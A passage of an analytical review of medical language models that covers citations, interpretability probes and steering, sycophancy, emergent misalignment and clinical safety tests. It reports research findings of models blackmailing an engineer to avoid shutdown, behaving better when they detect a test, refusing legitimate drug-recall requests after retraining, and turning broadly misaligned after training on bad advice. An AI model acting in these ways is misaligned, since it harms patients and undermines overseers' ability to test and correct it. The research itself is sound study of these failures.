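*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers with citations on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from a retrieval system built on Llama-4 Scout, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

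The citations helped show whether the system was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who checked the sources found at least one that supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. But citations that seemed to support a wrong answer could also mislead physicians. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did.

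These last numbers are small, and physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been more willing to call a citation supportive. Every physician also saw citations, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from them. Still, it suggests that citations are useful only if they are accurate, and physicians judged only 60.6% of the individual sources supportive. Before buying a system, hospitals could check its citations by having specialists compare a sample of its answers with the passages it cites.

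Links to the patient's own record are easier to check than links to medical literature, because the doctor doesn't have to interpret a study or decide whether it applies to this patient. If a draft note states that a patient has no allergies, a link could open the recording at the moment the patient said so. If a summary reports a high potassium level, a link could open the laboratory result. This is close to the basic traceability that Mesinovic and colleagues want for paperwork, and developers can provide it without any advance in interpretability. But links don't help doctors notice omissions, such as the swollen calf left out of the breathless patient's summary.

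Patients who use a chatbot alone can open its sources too, but they may not be able to judge them. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy on a five-point scale, and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and found them about equally trustworthy. The groups were tiny, and the laypeople were about 25 years old on average. But a well-written explanation of why he had probably strained a muscle, with a link to a genuine page about muscle strain, might only make the man with chest pain more likely to stay at home.

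## Can reading a model's internals prevent clinical errors?

Researchers who distrust a model's written reasons can examine its internal activity instead. As an LLM processes a message, each layer represents the text as a new set of numbers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers at each layer for every word or part of a word. Nobody can tell from looking at these numbers whether they contain any sign of a heart attack, so researchers have developed tools to read and change them.

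### Four methods a clinician may meet

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activity. To train one, researchers need the activity produced by many messages and a doctor's judgement of whether each message described a hazard. The probe gives every number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{hazard}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

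Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* is a function that converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. For each new message, the formula converts the model's activity into a probability without changing the model's answer.

A sparse autoencoder helps researchers find out what a model's internal activity represents. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activity into a much longer list of features, most of which should be zero for any one text. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of chest pain and another to requests for reassurance.

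Steering changes the answer. Researchers choose a direction, *v*, which is another list of numbers, and add it to the activity while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers can alter a model's answer to a message by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction, *v*. They might calculate *v* by averaging the activity on hazards the model caught and subtracting the average on hazards it missed. The value of *α* sets how hard they push.

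Developers have to build a concept bottleneck into a model from the start. Part of the computation passes through named concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1. For each message, the model outputs these scores along with its answer. If the score for "chest pain" is wrongly low, a researcher can raise it and see whether the advice changes.

### Trying to repair missed emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested all four methods on triage, using 400 short cases. Physicians judged 144 of these to be hazards and 256 to be benign. One physician had written 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 were hazards. The hazards ranged from anaphylaxis and overdoses to missed prescriptions and breaches of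 privacy.

The study used two models with about 8 billion parameters each, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which has a concept bottleneck with 33,732 medical concepts, caught 51 (35%). It caught both heart emergencies that the physician had written but missed all three neurological ones.

A linear probe on Qwen's activity did much better, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The probe ranked about 36,200 of the 36,864 possible pairs correctly.

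The models' internal activity seemed to contain the information needed to spot nearly every hazard, but their answers missed more than half. Basu and colleagues then tried to use that activity to correct the answers.

| Attempted repair | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
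| Sparse-autoencoder steering in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching in Qwen, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering with a "truthfulness" direction in Qwen, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the cases the physician wrote. Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and the best result came from switching the hazard concepts off, which suggests that any change just reshuffled the answers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to follow Rudin's advice to use only models that people can read. Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, calls it the first inherently interpretable language model, but 99.92% of its concept scores were below 0.01, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contributed very little to its answers.

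The last two rows of the table describe almost the same method, applied at neighbouring layers. Both add the difference between the model's average activity on caught hazards and its average activity on missed ones. At low strength, each corrected exactly as many cases as it made wrong. The highest strength produced the best result in the study, a net gain of 15 hazards, but left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

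Even that result may be too favourable. The researchers calculated the direction from the same hazards on which they tested it, and they ran out of computing time before they could try a random direction at the same strength. They also don't report how the push affected the benign cases, which matters because a push that made Qwen tell everyone to call an ambulance would correct every missed hazard but be useless for triage.

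### How much had the model really missed?

The scoring software searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the instructions described a care coordinator passing on the patient's message, so a sensible reply might well be "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the software counted as a miss. When Basu and colleagues used a better scoring program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. For about 40 of its 79 "missed" hazards, it had therefore recommended action in other words.

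Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the steering results, because they scored the answers the same way before and after steering. However, they also used those scores to calculate the steering direction, which may partly separate "call your doctor" from "contact the provider". If so, some of the 19 corrections may have changed only the wording.

The complete failure of sparse-autoencoder steering is hard to interpret too. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only the 400 cases because they found no ready-made one for this model. They identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but increasing the top 20 changed no classifications, and neither did doubling the increase or changing random features instead. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change. The change may also have been too small to affect anything, so the result is weak evidence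 that steering would fail with a better autoencoder.

The experiment does show that finding information inside a model and getting the model to use it are different problems. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models that answered medical questions. Researchers could detect errors from the models' internal activity, but a fixed adjustment to that activity did not correct them. Neither study tested retraining, which Basu and colleagues suggest might work where steering failed.

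### Could the probe serve as an alarm?

A hospital might not need to repair the model if it could use the probe to alert a nurse. Suppose the man with chest pain gets advice to rest, but the probe gives his message a high hazard score. The software could hold back the reply and alert the nurse. Basu and colleagues propose this use, and it is more promising than steering because an alarm only has to detect the danger.

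The AUROC of 0.982 overstates how close we are to such an alarm. The probe had learned from hundreds of physician-labelled cases, while Qwen had to answer without any, so some of the "knowledge" may be in the probe rather than in Qwen. The probe also scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing, so a simple program using only the words in each message might do nearly as well without an LLM.

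Another problem is that most of the hazard cases were written by the physician, while most of the benign cases were real patient messages. A program that could recognize only the physician's writing style would reach an AUROC of about 0.83 on this dataset. The probe did much better, so it must have picked up more than style, but nobody can tell how much worse it would do if all the messages came from real patients.

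*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examined probes that flag wrong answers to medical questions. Developers tend to train such probes on textbook prose, whereas patients write in everyday language and doctors in shorthand. The study concludes that probes can monitor answers within one dataset but are not yet a safety check that transfers to other datasets. A hospital would probably have to retrain a probe on its own patients' messages and test it again whenever the developer updated the model.

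An alarm that reads a model's internals also has to be better than one that reads only the text. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong error detector from information in the output. Adding the model's internal activity raised the detector's AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Many studies report how well a probe does alone, which can make internal activity seem more useful than it would be to a hospital that already had a good output checker.

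A fair test of the alarm would use new messages from real patients, with hazardous and benign messages from the same source. The researchers would choose the probe and its alarm threshold before the test. They would give the same messages to a simple text classifier and to a second LLM that checked the first one's advice, then count how many dangerous replies each method caught and how many false alarms it gave.

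False alarms matter because most messages are harmless. Suppose an alarm goes off for 95% of hazardous messages and 5% of harmless ones. If 60 in 1,000 messages are hazardous, as in the real Medicaid messages, it goes off for 57 hazardous messages and 47 harmless ones. If only five in 1,000 are hazardous, there are about ten false alarms for each true one, and a busy nurse may start to ignore the alarm. Researchers would therefore need to study how nurses respond to it as well.

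### Looking inside larger medical models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with larger models and better tools in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*. They studied 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, including Google's medical model MedGemma-27B, and used ready-made autoencoders for most of them. Professional coders had already assigned diagnosis codes to the study's 8,617 hospital discharge summaries for billing, so the researchers could look for features that matched 17 broad groups of disease, such as diseases of the circulation.

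Every model had matching features. At the best layer, a single feature could separate one disease group from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in Google's Gemma family. The features responded much more strongly to a full clinical story than to a disease name alone, and hardly at all to text about sport or food. They also worked on questions written by patients, although less well.

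Vaidyanathan and colleagues then steered three models while they wrote diagnoses for 1,624 patients each. Pushing the models towards the correct disease group produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients. A random push did not help, and a push towards the wrong group made the diagnoses worse.

But the researchers needed to know the correct group before they could push towards it. They reason that a hospital usually knows which department is treating the patient. That would not help a triage chatbot, and even in hospital it could make an early mistake harder to correct. For example, if the breathless patient whose swollen calf suggested a blood clot in the lungs were on a respiratory ward, the software would push towards lung diseases, but the coding system counts such a clot as a circulatory disease.

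The study also helps explain Basu and colleagues' results. In the Qwen models, steering worked best 60% to 85% of the way through the network, even though researchers could read the disease group almost equally well at other depths. Basu and colleagues applied their autoencoder halfway through Qwen, where it did nothing, and got their best result at layer 23 of 28, about 82% of the way through. Researchers who want to repair a model may have to search for the best place to intervene separately from the best place to read the information.

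Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity could predict which of two answers a clinician would prefer. A surgical trainee and a medical student compared answers about bone, joint and muscle problems without knowing how the researchers had prompted the model. Overall, they preferred the answer with the stronger matching activity 56% of the time, which could easily be chance. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity, they did so 76% of the time. Software might use this activity to choose between drafts, but two raters in one specialty are too few to show that it would work elsewhere, and a preferred answer is not necessarily safe.

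### Full understanding has no date

These studies look for particular pieces of information in a model. Understanding everything that leads to an answer is much harder, and two of the best-known teams working on it have changed their priorities. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described how a Google DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to safety problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

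Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model. The first copy turns numbers representing the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. Training makes the descriptions more informative because the numbers are harder to rebuild when important information is missing.

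For the man with chest pain, such a tool might produce "possible heart attack, user wants reassurance" even though the model's answer mentioned only a strained muscle. That would suggest a fault in alignment rather than a gap in medical knowledge. But an LLM writes the description, and its training does not directly reward accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools now support Anthropic's monitoring of deployed models, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

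Some researchers are more optimistic about full understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons can be interpreted. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses audited in Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These audits are preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also be only a first step towards explaining a piece of medical advice, which depends on a great many neurons working together.

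### What "wait for interpretability" could mean

If the threshold is full understanding, it amounts to an open-ended ban, because nobody can say when researchers will reach that understanding and there is no agreed test to show that they have. Cammarata may be right, but the claim is still a working hypothesis, and a hospital can't plan around it.

Regulators could set a narrower condition by requiring a system to have an internal monitor that catches a stated share of its dangerous errors. Basu and colleagues similarly want regulators to ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors. Developers would have to do much of the work, because a hospital that uses a commercial model through the company's website can't see the model's internal activity. Basu and colleagues chose Qwen partly because anyone can download it.

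However, a condition like this is a form of clinical validation, because it would test the alarm by counting the errors it catches. If a second LLM caught more errors by reading the answers, a regulator would have no good reason to insist on the probe.

Regulators could also require developers to use interpretability after something goes wrong. If a chatbot sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, the developer could examine the model's internal activity to find the cause, then check whether a correction has removed the fault. Testing only the model's answers can give a misleading picture of whether the fault is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied methods meant to make models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, a medical model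 that had stopped giving an outdated drug dose in tests might still give it when a doctor worded the question differently. This requirement would not delay any system, and developers could start meeting it with the tools they already have.

Monitoring a model's internals has the clearest advantage over reading its answers when the answers show no sign of a problem. Lindsey reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for catching faults. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the translated activity mentioned a test but Claude's own text did not. A model that behaved better whenever it detected a test could do well in a clinical trial with simulated patients, then give worse advice to real ones.

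## Is misalignment a danger to patients, and can it be fixed?

A chatbot's bad advice may come from a gap in its medical knowledge or from a failure of alignment. Asking for the medical fact on its own is a rough way to tell which. An investigator could take the chatbot that told the man with chest pain to rest and ask it a plain exam question about a 58-year-old whose chest has felt tight for an hour. If it picks muscle strain again, it probably lacks the knowledge, and more medical training might help. If it picks a heart attack, it had the knowledge, but something in the conversation kept it from using that knowledge in its reply.

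### Letters that rest on a false claim

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, used drug names to separate the two. After showing that five models could match the brand and generic names of common drugs almost perfectly, they asked each model to write persuasive letters warning people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. This makes no sense, because the brand-name and generic versions are the same drug. Tylenol, for example, is acetaminophen, so switching from one to the other would not avoid the side effects.

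Each model got 50 such requests, and three of the five wrote every letter. The researchers then added two hints to the requests, telling the model that it could refuse and that it should recall how the brand and generic names were related before answering.

| Model (2023–24) | Refused without hints | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
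| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 of 50 | At least 33 of 50 |

When told only that they could refuse, GPT-4 and GPT-4o turned down just over 60% of the requests, and a developer can give that permission in any product. The second hint works only if someone knows in advance which fact the model will need, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this for every false request.

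Further training worked better. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of good refusals, then tested them without hints on cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. The improvement carried over to requests about singers and writers with two names. Scores on general and medical benchmarks barely changed.

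However, the retrained models also refused some legitimate requests, 5 of 20 for GPT-4o-mini and 8 of 20 for Llama3-8B. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. But half of those 20 requests concerned real drug recalls, and a refusal could delay a pharmacist who needed to warn patients about one. Developers who train a model to disagree more have to measure how often it refuses legitimate requests as well as how often it complies with requests it should refuse.

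These models are old, and a patient who believed one of the letters would usually just take the same drug under another name. The danger is greater if the patient thinks the two drugs are different and takes both, because too much acetaminophen can damage the liver. Suggestions still sway newer models, as Afolabi and colleagues showed by planting hints in their experiment.

The likely cause is the phase of training in which people choose between answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström et al., 2025) points out that assuming the user is right makes a model seem more helpful. It cites a finding that models do much worse at simple arithmetic when the user states that 1 + 1 = 956446.

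### Reassurance that brings people back

Commercial incentives may make sycophancy worse. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that developers want models that people find helpful and keep using, whereas good care often needs friction. The paper mainly discusses mental health, where a therapist may have to withhold reassurance or gently challenge a belief.

Obsessive–compulsive disorder shows why friction is useful in therapy. A woman who fears infection might ask a chatbot whether she could have caught HIV from a door handle. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026), an LLM may treat her fear as reasonable, list some very unlikely ways she could have been infected, and reassure her. A therapist would instead help her find out for herself that what she fears does not happen. The chatbot's answer may calm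 her for a while, but she is then likely to ask again, which gives the company a frequent user.

This account of how an incentive could harm patients is plausible, but Williams and colleagues offer no new data to support it. They rely on research showing that sycophancy persists in leading models, on the history of social media, and on lawsuits over chatbot conversations. None of this shows that a developer trained a model to keep people talking, or that such training caused the harm. People may simply prefer answers that agree with them, whether or not the company makes money from longer conversations.

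The argument also depends on who pays for the software. A company that sells note-drafting software to hospitals gains little when a doctor spends longer using it. A private therapist gains when a patient keeps coming back, but professional codes and supervision limit the temptation to prolong treatment, and Williams and colleagues want equivalents for AI. Developers could help settle the question by disclosing whether they use engagement as a signal in training. Researchers could also compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether training rewarded continued use.

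### Wrong health answers that change the whole model

Hospitals can cause misalignment by accident if they train a model further on bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 health questions with wrong answers. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, to test for malicious or unethical behaviour. The model became broadly misaligned, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment, while models trained on correct health advice did not.

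About a quarter of the 44 questions concerned health, so a model that had only learned to give bad health advice would fail some of them. But training models on wrong advice about law, personal finance or car maintenance had a similar effect. When the researchers asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that other teams have reproduced the effect in several families of models.

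Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder. They found a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on wrong advice then makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

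Hospitals most need to know how much bad data it takes to misalign a model. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when a quarter of the health answers it was trained on were subtly wrong. At 5%, its answers to the 44 questions showed no misalignment, but the feature had already become more active. In this case, looking inside the model gave an earlier warning than testing its answers.

Few hospitals are likely to have training data in which a quarter of the answers are wrong. Ordinary text written by people mostly did not cause the problem in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Mixing in other material may also help. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained small models on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary chat, and the two that received bad medical advice showed negligible broad misalignment. The risk is probably higher when an attacker plants wrong answers, or when a hospital trains a model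 on another model's answers, in which one mistake may recur thousands of times.

The damage seems fairly easy to repair, at least in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code, and almost eliminated its broad misbehaviour by retraining it on 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on correct health advice reduced the broad misbehaviour nearly as much, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

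Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones reduced broad misalignment by about a third, while deleting the same answers had little measurable effect. A hospital that finds wrong answers in its training data should therefore ask a clinician to correct them. It should also test the retrained model on questions unrelated to medicine.

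### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on how well alignment training works, though none of it concerns patients. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models could achieve a goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

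The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples. The researchers got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text by instead using examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This version also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour.

Training directly on cases like the test was risky because it improved the test score without much improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

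The same could happen with a medical chatbot. One trained on thousands of cases in which patients play down chest pain might pass every test of that kind and still be too ready to reassure the woman with the sudden headache. So evaluators should test for sycophancy with illnesses and wordings that the developer did not use in training.

Researchers can make quick progress on failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten such failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against. The best methods also did better than those from 28 experienced human researchers.

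Lindsey was less encouraging in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the other results, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that their best methods carried over to the situations they tested but accept that the model could still misbehave in others. Lindsey also notes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to check what training has changed.

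Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Williams and colleagues think such constitutions are too general for clinical work, because they do not specify when reassurance would make an anxious patient worse. They want clinicians and patients to help write a clinical version. This is sensible, but nobody yet knows how much better a model trained on it would behave.

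### When the reward covers only part of the job

Two medical projects from 2026 show how much depends on what developers choose to reward. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained a small medical model on records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The first version learned from examples that contained both reasoning and a treatment plan. The researchers then gave a second version extra training that rewarded it for matching the doctor's recorded decisions. They call this alignment, but the reward measured correct answers and had nothing to do with values:

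$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}}$$

The four parts score the type of infertility, the regimen for stimulating the ovaries, the starting dose and the choice of treatment. Each is 1 if it matches the doctor's choice and 0 otherwise, except that a dose earns full credit within 25 units of the doctor's and half credit within 50. For example, a plan with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off would get a weighted score of 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The quality of the reasoning given with the plan does not affect the score.

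The extra training raised average accuracy only from 76.7% to 77.1%. Two specialists compared the versions on 100 cases without knowing which was which. They chose the simpler version's answer as best in 51% of judgements, the rewarded version's in 26% and the doctor's original plan in 23%. They also rated the simpler version slightly higher for its reasoning and for how workable its plan was, but chance could explain those differences.

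"Paradox" is too strong a word for these results. Of the two specialists, who both helped write the study, one preferred the simpler version to the rewarded one 77.5% of the time and the other only 54%. The rewarded version also made unsupported statements slightly less often. Still, the study illustrates the real problem that training improves what the reward measures and may neglect the rest. Williams and colleagues mention a clearer example from health care, where using patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs produced racial bias.

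In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, directly for safety and ethics. They first gave it medical questions that physicians had checked, along with examples about matters such as consent, privacy and drug safety. They then rewarded it for responding well to about 10,000 unsafe or manipulative requests.

| Test (higher is better) | Original model | After training on examples | After rewards as well |
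|---|---|---|---|
| Medical safety | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Medical ethics | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Medical exams | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.6 |

The exam scores barely moved, so the training seems to have changed the model's behaviour more than its medical knowledge. But the safety test covers topics such as infection control and adverse event reporting, which a model can learn as facts, so some of the gain may be knowledge. The tests also have the same number of categories as the training data, nine for safety and eleven for ethics. If the categories are the same, Kutasov and colleagues' warning applies, and the scores may overstate how well the model would handle other kinds of problem.

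Ding and colleagues also compared SafeMed-R1 with five junior doctors on 30 written cases, each containing a medication hazard such as a dangerous drug combination. Experts rated the model's answers about as correct as the doctors' and better on medication safety. The results are promising, but they do not show how the model would respond to a patient who kept insisting on a dangerous drug.

### Would ordinary clinical testing catch it?

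People who think clinical validation is enough can reasonably reply that misalignment matters to patients only when it produces errors, so a trial that measures errors needs no separate threshold for alignment. A missed heart attack does the same harm whether the chatbot lacked the medical knowledge or wrongly agreed with the patient. Investigators can count the missed heart attacks and leave the developer to find the cause.

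This is convincing for errors that appear within a single conversation. Chen and colleagues found severe sycophancy by sending each model 50 requests, without needing to examine the models' internal workings. But the tests need to include patients who argue, plead or insist that nothing is wrong.

Harms that build up over months are harder to catch. Williams and colleagues worry that a chatbot may gradually make people dependent on it, help them avoid what they fear, or strengthen distorted beliefs. The woman who fears infection might ask about door handles, taps and handrails 200 times in a year. Each time the chatbot could truthfully reassure her that the risk is negligible, and a doctor who checked any one answer would approve it. The harm would come from the repetition, so software that screens messages one at a time would miss it too.

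Investigators could still measure this harm if they followed people for long enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people with mild obsessive–compulsive disorder normally get much worse within a year, and that regular use of a chatbot raises this to 13%. A trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that large is feasible for a product with millions of users. Slow harm is therefore a reason to demand longer studies that measure symptoms as well as accuracy, but it is not in itself a reason to wait until researchers have solved alignment.

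The reply has two weak points. A model may behave better when it detects a test, although investigators can reduce that problem by studying ordinary use. A developer may also replace the model before a year-long trial ends, and a regulator would then have to judge the new version partly on how the developer had trained and monitored it. Williams and colleagues want regulators to assess that kind of evidence under a standard they call alignment plausibility.

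Developers could also check their own records between trials for harm that develops slowly, if users agreed. Someone who asks about the same fear more and more often may be getting worse, but a company that judged its product by usage might count her as a success.

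## What tests and trials have found so far

So far, researchers have mostly measured LLMs' mistakes in tests outside patient care. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) cites a review that found 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomized trials.

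### Severe errors in written consultations

NOHARM is one of the most detailed tests of the harm a model's advice could do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, rewritten so that nobody could identify the patients. Across these cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Taking an action rated 1 could do severe harm, and so could leaving out an action rated 9. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

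In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an immunotherapy infusion. Her doctor asked whether she could have her next dose, due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Software then compared each answer with the physicians' ratings.

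The latest version, from mid-2026, reports mainly on 20 LLMs and four tools built for clinicians that search medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so every system was better than inaction, though the worst were not much better.

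Earlier news coverage gave different figures. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reported in January 2026 that the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst more than 40. Those figures count errors, and one bad answer can contain several, so they can't be compared directly with the share of cases affected.

Wu and colleagues also gave each plan an overall score:

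$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*P* is the share of the plan's recommendations that the physicians thought appropriate, and *R* is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both weight each action by its consequences, counting mild as 1, moderate as 8 and severe as 24. Suppose a patient needs three actions. Omitting either of the first two would have severe consequences, and omitting the third would have mild ones. A plan includes one of the first two and the third, and adds a moderately harmful drug. Then *P* is 25/33, *R* is 25/49 and the score is 0.61.

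The researchers used this score to compare models with doctors. They recruited 101 US generalist physicians, each of whom worked on two cases with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many of the AI systems did alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's, because the doctors and the model tended to miss different things.

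More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and some may be less serious than they sound. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might reasonably arrange without being told. The cases were also puzzling outpatient problems that were seldom urgent, and nobody acted on the advice. The individual percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the ranking of systems, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real care.

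Another test suggests that models tend to fail on the same questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models that a hospital could run on its own computers. On average, 12.0% of the answers could have led to meaningful harm if a doctor had acted on them. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a dangerous answer. Bolla and colleagues warned against treating agreement between models as confirmation, and these results support that warning more strongly than their own evidence did. Wu and colleagues got better results by combining models from different companies, but only if a strong model did the final review.

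Wind and colleagues also gave the models supporting text. A short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer cut the rate of dangerous errors to 2.6%, but no hospital could provide that for a real patient. When software searched a radiology reference site instead, the rate fell only to 9.6%. How much search helps depends on whether it finds the right passage.

### Did ChatGPT Health fail at triage or at multiple choice?

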